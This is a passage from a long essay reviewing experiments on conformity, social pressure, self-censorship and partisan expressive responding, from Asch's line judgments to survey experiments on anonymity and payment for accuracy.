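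Students who judged the lines alone, in writing, made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Participants who faced the group made mistakes in 36.8 per cent of the rounds in which the group answered wrongly. Twenty-nine of the 123 never yielded, and six yielded all 12 times. Nearly two-thirds of the answers in these rounds were still correct, and Asch complained that psychologists focused so much on submission that they neglected people's ability to resist it.

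Asch interviewed all the participants afterwards and reported their explanations in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Some who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others suspected that the group was following its first speaker like sheep, but went along anyway. Some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. A few of those who never yielded came to believe that the majority was right, but thought it their duty to report what they saw. A participant's public answer was therefore a poor guide to his private belief, whether or not he yielded. The interviews are also imperfect evidence, since everyone who yielded underestimated how often he had done so.

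Asch then varied the number of opponents. One had little effect. Participants erred 13.6 per cent of the time against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but adding more made little difference. A single ally who gave the right answer cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Participants liked this ally, but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

An ally could help by making dissent less lonely or by adding evidence for the right answer. Asch partly separated these effects by planting a dissenter who chose a line even worse than the majority's. Errors fell to 9 per cent, even though this dissenter gave nobody a reason to pick the correct line. He might have helped by showing that people in the room could misjudge lines, so evidence could still have played a part. But the result suggests that a community can gain from a mistaken dissenter, because the dissent makes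 it easier for others to say what they see.

The benefit of having an ally could be lost during the experiment. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and participants' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when he instead left the room, supposedly to see the dean, which suggests that his switching sides affected participants more than his absence did.

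### Conforming for approval and conforming for information

If people judge lines like Asch's correctly 99 times in 100, and three of them independently contradict a fourth, the three are thousands of times more likely to be right. Someone who cared only about the truth, and trusted the others' eyesight as much as his own, should therefore have agreed with them. So Asch's percentages alone cannot show that anyone cared about status.

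Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate the two motives. They called an influence normative if it led people to conform to what others expected of them, and informational if it led people to accept what others said as evidence about reality. Their 101 participants, students at New York University, each judged two series of lines and faced wrong answers from the group 24 times in all. In the face-to-face version, three accomplices answered aloud, as in Asch's experiment. In the anonymous version, participants sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Some participants wrote down their own answer before they learned anyone else's.

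| Situation | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a pad and later erased | 3.9 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on paper, which the participant later threw away | 1.4 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on paper, signed and handed in | 1.4 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |

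Participants made only about a sixth fewer errors when they answered anonymously. Deutsch and Gerard concede that many did not realize their answers were anonymous, so a better procedure might have reduced errors further. Even so, the remaining errors are hard to explain by a wish for approval alone. Participants also made more errors when the experimenter took the lines away before they answered, as one would expect if they relied on others when less sure.

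The prize had the most striking effect. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the members of the five groups, out of twenty, that made the fewest mistakes. A participant who copied an answer he thought wrong hurt his own team's chances, yet errors more than doubled. Seven of the fifteen people in this condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others, while nobody did in the anonymous condition without a prize. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that belonging to a group made approval matter more to participants. However, the prize also gave participants a reason to think their teammates were trying harder, which would make the teammates' answers better evidence and may explain some of the increase in errors.

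Writing an answer down first reduced conformity more than anonymity did, and it takes almost no effort. Even writing on an erasable pad that nobody else would see helped, perhaps because it stopped participants from revising their memory of what they had first thought. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that a group can expect its members to stand by their own observations "without slavish regard for popularity", and that the wish to meet others' expectations then encourages independence.

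### How well the result has held up

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies that used Asch's task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Participants went along with the group 29 per cent of the time on average, and 25 per cent of the time in strict replications. Conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s. It tended to be higher in countries whose people put the group before the individual. This is some evidence that a society's norms affect how readily people yield, but it is weak because 97 of the studies were American and ten of the 17 countries contributed only one study each.

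Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between experiments where the majority would learn people's answers and those where it would not. They had expected less conformity when the majority would never learn the answers, as should happen if people conform mostly to win approval. Only 14 of the studies had kept answers from the majority, so Bond and Smith could have missed a modest effect.

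More recent replication attempts have also succeeded. FORRT's replication atlas, under *Studies of independence and conformity*, lists two, one in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, where participants followed the majority 35 per cent of the time, and one at the University of Bern. In Bern, Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, placed each of 210 students with five accomplices. Participants gave the group's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time. Another group of participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25 per cent, so payment reduced conformity but did not remove most of it. The payments were small, at most ten francs on top of a fee of twenty. Franzen and Mader told PsyPost, in *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments*, that rewards such as social reputation also deserve study.

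The same participants then answered five questions about Swiss politics after hearing accomplices all say yes or all say no. When the accomplices said yes to giving trade unions more power, 72 per cent of participants also said yes, compared with 29 per cent when the accomplices said no. For giving citizens more liberties, the figures were 81 and 33 per cent. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

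Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and think it remarkably close to the result with lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 38 points are the difference between participants pushed one way and participants pushed the other. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19 per cent of participants. The experiment cannot show how strong each push was, because nobody answered the questions without hearing a group first. Participants also did not answer again in private, which would have helped to show whether they had changed their minds or only their stated answers. Franzen and Mader add that their questions were moderate and that the students may have given them little thought. A person with a settled view on trade unions would presumably be harder to influence.

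### Why paying for accuracy can backfire

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) found in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* that making accuracy matter more can increase conformity, even though the drop from 33 to 25 per cent suggests that it would reduce conformity.

Their participants saw a photograph of a person and then had to pick that person out of a line-up of four. *The Importance of the Task* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) reports that two accomplices answered first and agreed on the wrong person on 26 of the trials. The experimenters told half of the participants that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20. They told the other half that it was only a pilot study. They also varied the difficulty, showing the photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten in the easy version, and the photograph for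 half a second and the line-up for one second in the hard version.

On the easy task, raising the importance of accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 per cent. On the hard task it increased conformity, and a second study found the same increase. Franzen and Mader point out that the first study had only 90 participants spread over four conditions, but the reversal makes sense. Suppose a participant thinks her own answer has probability *p* of being right and the group's answer has probability *g*. If a correct answer pays *m*, the payment adds

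*m*(*g* − *p*)

to the case for copying. After a long look she might put *p* at 0.95 and *g* at 0.7, and each extra dollar then counts against copying by 25 cents. After a half-second glimpse she might put *p* at 0.4 and *g* at 0.6, and each extra dollar counts in favour of copying by 20 cents. In both cases the prize makes her try harder to be right. On the hard task, the best way she can see to be right is to trust the others.

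Other experiments fit this pattern only in part. Franzen and Mader describe one by Bhanot and Williamson in which 391 people answered trivia questions online and could see the most popular answer to each. The more a correct answer paid, the more often they chose the popular one. In an experiment by Andersson and colleagues, however, paying individuals reduced conformity in predictions of share prices, even though these are hard to predict. Perhaps those participants did not think others knew any better.

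Many of the questions on which people gain or lose status are hard to judge directly, more like the half-second glimpse than the lines. Few residents of the councillor's town can check the stadium's accounts, so if the town fined everyone who turned out to be wrong, many would rely even more on what their neighbours said. Higher stakes make people more independent when they have grounds of their own, so a community also has to give its members some way to check popular statements.

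Copying can be sensible for each person and still make the group less accurate, as in Mann's model of people who choose one after another. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), an experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, shows this happening in an estimation task. People rewarded individually moved towards others' estimates, which narrowed the range of opinions and made the group's estimate worse. People rewarded as a group were unaffected by what others had said. This seems to contradict Deutsch and Gerard, whose group prize doubled conformity, so rewarding a group is no more reliable a way to improve its judgments than rewarding individuals. The tasks may explain the difference. When people estimate a quantity, some guess too high and others too low, so a group gains if its members' errors differ and partly cancel. A group matching lines gains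 nothing from such variety.

### Groups that expect criticism

In all of these experiments, any norm the group had was one the participants brought with them. To test whether a norm can make groups more accurate, an experimenter has to give different norms to similar groups and then set them a problem with a known answer. The usual problem is the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985.

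Suppose a committee of three is choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All three members know Ann's four strengths. Ben has seven strengths. All three members know one of them, and each member also knows two that the others don't. Each member therefore knows of four strengths for Ann and three for Ben, and arrives at the meeting favouring Ann. Their combined information favours Ben by seven strengths to four.

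If they vote at once, Ann wins unanimously. They can discover that Ben is better only if somebody mentions facts in his favour while everybody, including the speaker, still thinks he is worse. That member may seem to be obstructing an agreement. But groups can fail even if nobody cares how she looks. Suppose each member mentions any given fact she knows with probability 0.4. A fact that all three know then has about a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³) of coming up, compared with 40 per cent for a fact that only one of them knows, so the meeting will mostly go over what everyone already knew.

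Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), in *Quality of decision making and group norms*, gave groups a norm before setting them a problem of this kind. Some groups made a poster together, which encouraged them to value consensus, while others debated a contentious proposal, which encouraged them to value criticism. In two studies, the critical norm improved the groups' decisions and the consensus norm did not. Groups with a consensus norm placed more value on information that everyone already had, which appeared to explain the difference. In the second study, the same preparation made no difference to people who decided alone. This suggests that the debate changed how members dealt with each other, rather than just sharpening each person's thinking.

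This is the most direct laboratory evidence for Henderson's third claim. The groups differed only in what they had just learned to expect of one another, and those that expected criticism came closer to the truth. The evidence still doesn't closely match what Henderson describes, because Postmes and colleagues measured how much members valued a piece of information rather than how much they respected the person who supplied it. It also comes from only two studies, compared with the 133 that Bond and Smith used for Asch's effect.

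Hidden-profile experiments also make criticism look more useful than it is, because the experimenter always arranges for the group's first favourite to be wrong. As an invented example, suppose that a real committee's first favourite is the better candidate in 80 of 100 decisions, and that critical discussion corrects half of the mistakes but overturns one good choice in ten. Criticism then corrects ten decisions and spoils eight. If the first favourite is right 90 times, criticism corrects five and spoils nine. A critical norm therefore helps most in communities whose first impressions are often wrong, and hidden-profile experiments do not show how common such communities are.

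Whereas Postmes and colleagues varied the group's norm, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues varied members' initial preferences. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), they asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. Groups hardly ever found the best candidate when all three members initially preferred the same wrong one. They did better when members preferred different candidates, even if all those candidates were wrong, just as a dissenter who misjudged the lines had still helped in Asch's work. They did better still if one of them preferred the best candidate. Groups that disagreed discussed the case more intensively and focused less on information all members already had.

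In 2002, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied whether 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, sought out information that supported what their group already preferred. Real disagreement among the members did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the group. Listeners know that a devil's advocate may not mean what she says, so her objections tell them little about what anyone really thinks. For the same reason, objecting does little harm to her standing. A norm that only provides for official objections may therefore not make people with real doubts any more likely to speak up.

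### Answering to an audience

Psychologists have also studied how speakers respond to accountability, the expectation that they will have to justify their views to others. In 1983 Philip Tetlock had people write down their thoughts on questions such as affirmative action. Some expected to explain their views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose opinions they did not know. People who knew their listener's politics shifted their views towards the listener's, while those who did not know thought in more complex ways, weighing both sides.

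In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the field, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and judges people's reasoning more than their conclusions. People who have already committed to a position tend to spend the extra effort defending it.

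The timing of accountability helps show whether an audience changes people's beliefs or only their words. In another of Tetlock's experiments from 1983, people read the evidence in a criminal case and tended to give too much weight to whatever came first. This bias appeared in people who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, but not in those who knew beforehand. If accountability only made people choose their words more carefully, a late warning should have worked as well as an early one. The early warning seems to have changed how people read the evidence, which supports Williams's view that social expectations can affect beliefs, though here they made the beliefs more accurate.

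A community that wants to reward truth will find Lerner and Tetlock's conditions hard to apply. Speakers can't tailor their statements to an audience whose views they don't know, but members of a lasting community usually know quite well what their colleagues think. Lerner and Tetlock's advice to judge the process also fits poorly with the models in which status-seeking promoted truth because only correct answers earned credit. The two can be partly reconciled, because a single correct answer may be luck and may take years to establish, whereas colleagues can examine someone's reasoning straight away. But they need to be able to recognise good reasoning. If they share a bad standard of evidence, of the kind Müller describes, judging the process will only enforce that standard more strictly.

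### Strangers and lasting communities

Most of these participants spent an hour or less with people they might never see again. The experiments may therefore underestimate the pull of approval, since dissent had no consequences for participants afterwards. The evidence is mixed. At one of Asch's three colleges, the majority often consisted of the participant's own friends and acquaintances. Asch thought these students felt the conflict most deeply, but they did not yield significantly more than the others. Bond and Smith also found little difference between friends and strangers in American studies, whereas an experiment in Japan by Williams and Sogon found much more conformity among friends. Gerard and Rotter (1961) varied whether participants expected to do another task with the same group, but this made so little difference that Bond and Smith ignored it.

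These experiments all concern judgments about the lengths of lines. According to Loury and Golman, people lose standing for statements that reveal something about their loyalty or morals, and a student who misjudges a line in front of friends reveals nothing about either.

The effect of expecting vindication is also hard to study in an hour-long experiment. Asch once warned participants that he would identify the correct lines at the end of the series, and Bond and Smith record that this made no significant difference. Participants could be certain that the truth would come out in front of everyone, but they had little status to win from a roomful of near-strangers by being right about a line. Those who doubted their own eyes may also have expected the announcement to vindicate the majority. In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance of vindication was close to 1, but the reward for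 it was close to zero. The reward might be much larger in a community where people remember for years who was right.

The norms in these experiments also did not have to last. Postmes and colleagues established theirs in one task and tested them in the next. No member's career depended on the option the group first favoured, and members had no time to find that criticism is harder to tolerate than to praise. A lasting community also chooses and loses members, so it may come to value criticism because critics join, or stop hearing it because they leave. Researchers can observe such changes only in groups that stay together, as they have in studies of error reporting in hospitals.

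## Survey experiments on anonymity and payment for accuracy

An opinion on immigration reveals more about a person than misjudging the length of a line does. To test whether people adjust such opinions to please others, researchers randomly assign them to two groups and ask both the same questions, promising one group anonymity and leading the other to expect an audience. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers should come from the audience. On factual questions, researchers can also pay for correct answers and see whether fewer people endorse a popular falsehood.

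### Private and public answers at two universities

Between 2019 and 2023, Braghieri asked 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, with a series of political statements. The topics included Confederate statues, reparations for slavery and students' preferred pronouns. He assured one group that nobody, not even the research team, would connect their answers to them. He told the other group that about 200 fellow students would see each participant's answers, and at San Diego he showed these participants their first and last names on the screen.

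Students who expected an audience gave answers about 0.13 standard deviations closer to the view that was more acceptable on their campus. On individual statements the shift ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 of a point, and it was clearest for the statement that racial microaggressions were an important problem on campus. Expecting an audience made almost no difference on less sensitive subjects, such as import tariffs and school uniforms, so general caution doesn't explain the shift.

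Students who called themselves independents or Republicans shifted more than Democrats did, so anyone who took the public answers at face value would have underestimated how much the students disagreed with one another. Democrats may have had less room to move, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. On whether professors should have to use students' preferred pronouns, Democrats at San Diego averaged 8.3 out of 10 in private and the other students 6.0. If lack of room were the explanation, the difference in shifts should have been largest on the statements where many Democrats already chose the most approved answer, and Braghieri found no such pattern.

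The average shift was small, but because some students shifted more than others, the answers became much less informative to listeners. Braghieri could not observe anyone's true opinion, so he checked how well the San Diego answers predicted whether a student identified as a Democrat and how much of a possible $100 prize she would share with Athlete Ally, a non-profit that campaigns for transgender women's inclusion in women's sport. Students decided how much to share before they heard about any audience. The 30 to 50 per cent loss that Orlando reports is in mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

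The loss can also be measured by how well a listener could tell two students apart by their answers. Suppose the listener sees the answers of one Democrat and one student who is not a Democrat, and has to guess which is which. A good guesser would be right 82 per cent of the time with private answers and 75 per cent with public ones. If he had to tell donors from non-donors by their answers about transgender athletes, he would be right 83 per cent of the time with private answers and 73 per cent with public ones. Guessing at random would be right half the time, so his advantage over chance falls from 32 points to 25 in the first case and from 33 to 23 in the second. Mutual information grows roughly with the square of that advantage, so it falls by about 39 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second.

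These figures concern what listeners could learn about the students rather than about the world. Most of the statements were about what ought to happen, so students could please the audience without saying anything false about the world. One San Diego statement, that defunding the police would inevitably increase crime, was closer to a factual claim. A student who privately agreed with it but said she disagreed would mislead her listeners about the evidence she had seen as well as about herself.

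Braghieri then offered 656 other San Diego students a possible bonus for accurate guesses about the first group's answers. Unless something drew their attention to social pressure, they tended to assume that public answers were sincere. When they had to work out the private answers from the public ones, they overestimated how much the public ones were distorted. An earlier group at Santa Barbara, who had first seen two examples of how public and private answers compared, did not systematically overestimate this. So listeners know that people distort their public answers, but they don't think of it unprompted and they judge the amount badly. Since two examples seem to have helped, a community could probably teach its members to judge it better.

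*Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* gives a more favourable picture of listeners. In its two online discussion experiments, observers judged the spread of private opinions most accurately when the social incentives were strongest. The researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps people notice strong pressure and allow for it, but overlook the milder kind that Braghieri's students faced.

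### News about what other people think

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, used local results from the 2016 presidential election to change what people thought their neighbours believed. Hillary Clinton won the county that contains Pittsburgh, while Donald Trump won the wider metropolitan area. In 2018 the researchers recruited 1,600 people from that area and told half of them about Clinton's win and the other half about Trump's.

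They then offered each participant an extra dollar for authorising a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, whose founder they quoted on the need for a "European-American majority". The donation cost participants nothing. They promised half the participants anonymity and hinted to the others that their names might appear beside their decisions on a website for people from the same area.

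| What participants heard | Donated when anonymous | Donated when expecting an audience |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

Participants learned something about their neighbours but nothing about immigration. The news about Trump raised public donations by 13 points and left private donations unchanged. People therefore became more willing to donate in front of others, with no sign that what they privately wanted had changed. One survey session is too short to show whether years in a community that approved of the donation would change their private views too.

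Participants who heard about Trump's victory guessed that 50 per cent of local voters agreed with the founder's view, while those who heard about Clinton's guessed 43 per cent. Bursztyn and colleagues asked for these guesses after the donation, so some donors may have guessed high to justify donating. The experiment also cannot show whether the news about Trump removed a stigma or the news about Clinton created one, because every participant heard one or the other. An earlier experiment around the 2016 election suggests that Trump's popularity removed a stigma.

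Golman's model predicted that people would feel freer when more of their neighbours held the approved values, but people in Pittsburgh felt freer when they heard that fewer did. The two findings are compatible because everyone in the community in Golman's model admires the same values, whereas a donor in Pittsburgh could expect some neighbours to approve of the donation.

In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues measured favourable treatment directly by giving 1,830 Democrats $2 each to divide with a person who had authorised the donation. The Democrats gave similar amounts to people who had donated anonymously and to people who had donated publicly where Clinton had won. They gave significantly more to people who had donated publicly where Trump had won. A donor there might only have been trying to fit in, so his donation was weaker evidence of his character. Loury and the other modellers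 assumed that listeners reason this way, and the Democrats did so with their own money at stake.

People may also speak more freely when they learn that others are speaking, whatever those others think. In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) asked 3,152 Americans whether trans women should be able to compete in women's sport, and whether many people are too sensitive about race. They then asked permission to post each answer, with the participant's name, on a public Twitter page. Only 24 per cent agreed overall, compared with about 40 per cent of people who gave strongly left-wing answers, although conservative answers were more common in the sample.

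Before deciding, some participants read that 60 or 67 per cent of an earlier group, depending on the question, had agreed to publish. Others read that 13 or 7 per cent had. All the figures were real and came from American states where willingness was high or low. The high figures raised willingness by about 5 percentage points compared with the low ones. A follow-up that compared the high figures with no figure found a similar gain of 4.5 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the low figures may have caused part of the original difference by discouraging people.

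Reading about people who had lost their jobs over social media posts had a small and statistically unreliable effect. Participants may have already known about such cases, but they probably had little idea how many ordinary people were willing to publish.

Morales and Samahita also describe an experiment by Ho and Huang (2024), in which people with dissenting views spoke up more after learning that others were censoring themselves. Hearing that most people speak can have the same effect, because doubters learn that speaking is fairly safe, whereas when they hear about self-censorship they learn that others share their doubts.

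Participants who knew while answering that the researchers might publish their responses gave answers about 5 points further left on a 100-point scale, or 0.145 standard deviations. That is close to Braghieri's 0.13, and the sample was much broader than his, which came from students at two campuses. The estimate is less certain than his, though, because it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

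In *Can Social Pressure Stifle Free Speech?*, an earlier version of the work, Morales and Samahita (2023) argue that discouraging speech can improve public decisions. The people who care most will still speak, so policy will reflect strong feelings more than weak ones. They calculate that the prevailing norms raised total welfare, even though Republicans were worse off. The argument may hold for decisions about what people want, but it is a poor guide on matters of fact, because the people who know most may not be the ones who feel most strongly.

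### Paying for correct answers

Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts in American surveys, including facts they could look up. Some of this must be expressive responding. Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the 2017 photograph, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters, but the 2009 crowd was so plainly larger that hardly any of those who chose 2017 can have believed their answer.

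Most political facts are less obvious than this, so a wrong answer could be sincere. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tried to use payment to separate sincere wrong answers from insincere ones. In their first experiment, as described in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), everyone answered the same factual questions, but some people also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning. Payment shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 55 per cent in one experiment and 60 per cent in the other, according to Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013). Some participants in the second experiment could also earn a smaller sum for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap among them was about 80 per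 cent smaller than among unpaid participants.

A simplified calculation shows what each payment can reveal. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party. Giving the flattering answer is worth *c* to her in satisfaction, a correct answer pays *m*, and she thinks the flattering answer has probability *p* of being correct. She gives it if

*c* + *pm* > (1 − *p*)*m*, which is the same as *c* > (1 − 2*p*)*m*.

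Let *c* be 20 cents and *m* a dollar. If she thinks the answer that flatters her party has a 30 per cent chance of being right, the right-hand side is 40 cents, so she abandons it. If she gives it a 45 per cent chance, the right-hand side is only 10 cents, so she still chooses it even though she thinks it is probably false. Small payments can therefore fail to eliminate some insincere answers.

If she gives the flattering answer a 60 per cent chance of being right, no payment for correct answers will change her response. But that answer is worth 80 cents to her on average, so she would say "don't know" if that paid 85 cents. Someone who was 90 per cent sure would still answer. Paying for "don't know" can therefore shrink the gap further, because many partisans lean towards the flattering answer without much confidence. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics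 but often recognise this.

Payment may not be necessary to reduce partisan differences in answers to factual questions. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked two nationally representative samples about the state of the economy. They paid some participants for accuracy and showed others an on-screen appeal to answer correctly. Both methods significantly reduced the differences between supporters and opponents of the president's party. Prior and colleagues think many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for an opinion unless something prompts them to take it literally. On that view, a Republican who says that unemployment rose under a Democrat is expressing his opinion of the president, and is neither lying nor mistaken about the figures.

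Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, also paid for correct answers, but let people search for information before answering. Payment reduced the partisan gap in answers only modestly and did not change where people looked. Democrats and Republicans still preferred sources that suited their own side, much as they did when browsing the web at home. Someone who wants to win a prize and still consults a partisan source presumably trusts it, so Peterson and Iyengar think most of the remaining disagreement is sincere. Levy's account of misplaced trust would explain their result as well as Williams's account of social rewards does.

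In *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)information*, Rathje and colleagues (2023) tested how people judge news when they also have a reason to think about popularity. In four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged whether political news headlines were accurate. Paying them for correct judgements reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent, mainly because they accepted more true headlines that favoured the other party. In one experiment, paid participants rated 56 per cent of those headlines as accurate, compared with 38 per cent for unpaid participants.

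Another group could earn money both for accuracy and for identifying headlines that their own party would like. They accepted 46 per cent of the true headlines that suited the other side, which was not reliably more than the unpaid group accepted. Participants paid only for identifying what their party would like were less accurate than unpaid participants.

This last result comes closer than most to showing that attention to popularity changes what people take to be true. Nobody paid these participants to misjudge headlines, and they could have picked out the popular ones without getting worse at judging accuracy. However, they may simply have thought less about accuracy because they were busy with something else. The result also doesn't show whether the misjudgement would last beyond the survey.

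### What payment reveals about belief

People who drop a popular falsehood for a dollar may still believe it. A Republican who distrusts the government's unemployment figures knows that the researchers will use those figures to mark the answers. He can give the official number, collect the money and go on believing that the number is false. Payment would then close the gap between the parties even though his unpaid answer had been sincere.

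Payment can also make people think harder. An unpaid respondent may give the first answer that comes to mind, which for a loyal partisan will often be the flattering one, while a paid respondent may stop to remember what she has read. In that case the unpaid answer was careless rather than a pretence. So the 55 or 60 per cent of the partisan gap that disappeared in Bullock and colleagues' experiments is a mixture of pretence, carelessness and guesses about the answer key, and the remaining gap may still be partly due to people for whom the prize was too small.

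Researchers can reduce the problem with the answer key by asking about events that both sides will be able to see for themselves, or by combining several kinds of evidence. Graham and Yair (2024), in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, used more than one technique to test whether Republicans who said fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election really believed it. They found little expressive responding and concluded that most of them did.

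The effect of payment therefore depends on the subject. Few people have a firm view of how inflation changed under a 1980s president, and many will give up a guess that flatters their party if they are paid a dollar. But Republicans had heard for months from politicians and broadcasters they trusted that the 2020 election was stolen. It would be a mistake to apply the 60 per cent figure from questions like the one about inflation to questions about the election.

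Econlib (2013) questions how reassuring the experiments are, even if the unpaid answers were insincere. Bullock and colleagues had argued that worries about partisans living in different realities were overstated. But nobody pays voters for accuracy, and a mistaken vote has almost no consequences for the person who casts it. Voters are therefore in the same position as the unpaid respondents, and may vote based on claims they would drop if offered a gift card for a correct answer.

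The distinction between professing and believing still matters to a community that wants more truth. If members only profess a popular falsehood, changing the rewards for speaking could quickly lead them to say what they already know. Sincere believers would still repeat the falsehood until they saw evidence they trusted.

### Whether educated people are more affected

Henderson's evidence that educated people are especially sensitive to which views are in favour comes from surveys in which people report censoring themselves. In 2020 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that 62 per cent of Americans agreed that the political climate stopped them from saying things they believed because others might take offence. It also found that 25 per cent of people with no more than a high school education worried about losing their job or harming their career because of their political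 views, compared with 34 per cent of college graduates and 44 per cent of those with postgraduate degrees.

*Keeping Your Mouth Shut* (Gibson and Sutherland, 2023) similarly found that the share of Americans who did not feel free to speak their minds had tripled since the 1950s, to about four in ten in 2019, and that more educated people reported more self-censorship. Gibson and Sutherland think people were mainly worried about losing the goodwill of friends, family and neighbours, which fits Henderson's account well. Fear of the government explained little of the self-censorship.

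There is less evidence on what people do. In the experiments by Morales and Samahita, college graduates were about 5 percentage points less willing to publish their opinions than non-graduates of similar age, politics and employment. The difference was about 9 points among independents, smaller and statistically uncertain among Democrats, and absent among Republicans. If education made people more sensitive to status in general, the difference should have appeared among Republicans too. In Pittsburgh, the effect of the election news did not differ significantly by education, but an experiment of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

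Schaffner and Luks found that Trump voters with college degrees were more likely than those without to say that the emptier of two inauguration photographs showed more people. The educated voters were presumably no worse at comparing crowds, but they may have been quicker to recognise the photographs and realise what the question was really about.

Graduates might hold back more because they are more likely to have jobs in which employers and clients care about their opinions, and colleagues who mostly vote the same way. People without degrees might become just as careful in the same workplaces.

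The surveys also don't fit well with the rest of Henderson's claim. People who censor themselves still hold opinions their audience dislikes. If educated people do this more than others, they are to that extent hiding unpopular views rather than coming to believe popular ones. To show that education or cleverness makes people more likely to believe what suits their group, researchers need a test of judgement.

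Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea of identity-protective cognition. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) gave 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers to interpret. In one version, a rash had got better in 223 people who used a new skin cream and worse in 75. Among people who had not used the cream, it had got better in 107 and worse in 21. The rash improved in a smaller share of users (75 per cent) than non-users (84 per cent), but the cream can seem to work because 223 is much the largest number in the table.

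Other participants saw the same numbers in a table that compared crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that had not. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

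Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their ability to protect their standing in their group. A numerate person accepts the tempting answer if it pleases her, but if it displeases her, she works out the percentages and finds the mistake. The writers in Trivers's study similarly stopped watching videos of Mark as soon as they liked what they saw.

The experiment does not show that participants double-check the table for the sake of their standing. They answered privately, and someone with good reason to think that handgun bans reduce crime would be right to double-check a table that seemed to show otherwise. A doctor who reads that smoking prevents cancer will look for an error, whatever her friends think.

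Later researchers have also had trouble finding evidence that numeracy increases politically motivated reasoning. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people tended to read the data in favour of their politics, but highly numerate people did not do so more than others. When participants had to consider competing interpretations before choosing, the numerate were more likely to pick a correct one that contradicted their beliefs. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also found no link in *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*.

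There is therefore reasonably good evidence that educated Americans report more self-censorship, but only weak evidence that ability makes people more likely to believe what suits their side. Numeracy is also different from education, and neither measures how much a person wants status.

### What people report about their own silence

Surveys of self-censorship require respondents to describe their own motives, a problem the experiments mostly avoid. Someone who agrees with Cato's statement might be hiding a well-founded doubt about a public policy, or might have stopped telling a joke his colleagues find cruel. Gibson and Sutherland relied on a question about whether people felt as free to speak their minds as they used to. A 70-year-old and a 20-year-old answer it with very different pasts in mind, and someone who has never felt free can truthfully report no change.

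Interviews can produce much higher figures. In The College Fix's *88 percent of students pretend to have progressive views*, the researchers Romm and Waldman describe 1,452 confidential interviews at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. They asked students whether they had ever pretended to be more progressive than they were to succeed socially or academically, and 88 per cent said yes.

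A student who nodded along once in a seminar could truthfully say yes to that question. It also asks about pretence in only one direction, so the figure can't show how many students had ever pretended to be more conservative. The figure is compatible with Braghieri's experiment, in which the public answers of students in California differed from their private ones by a fraction of a point. Nearly everyone may occasionally misstate an opinion slightly, while most answers stay close to what people think.

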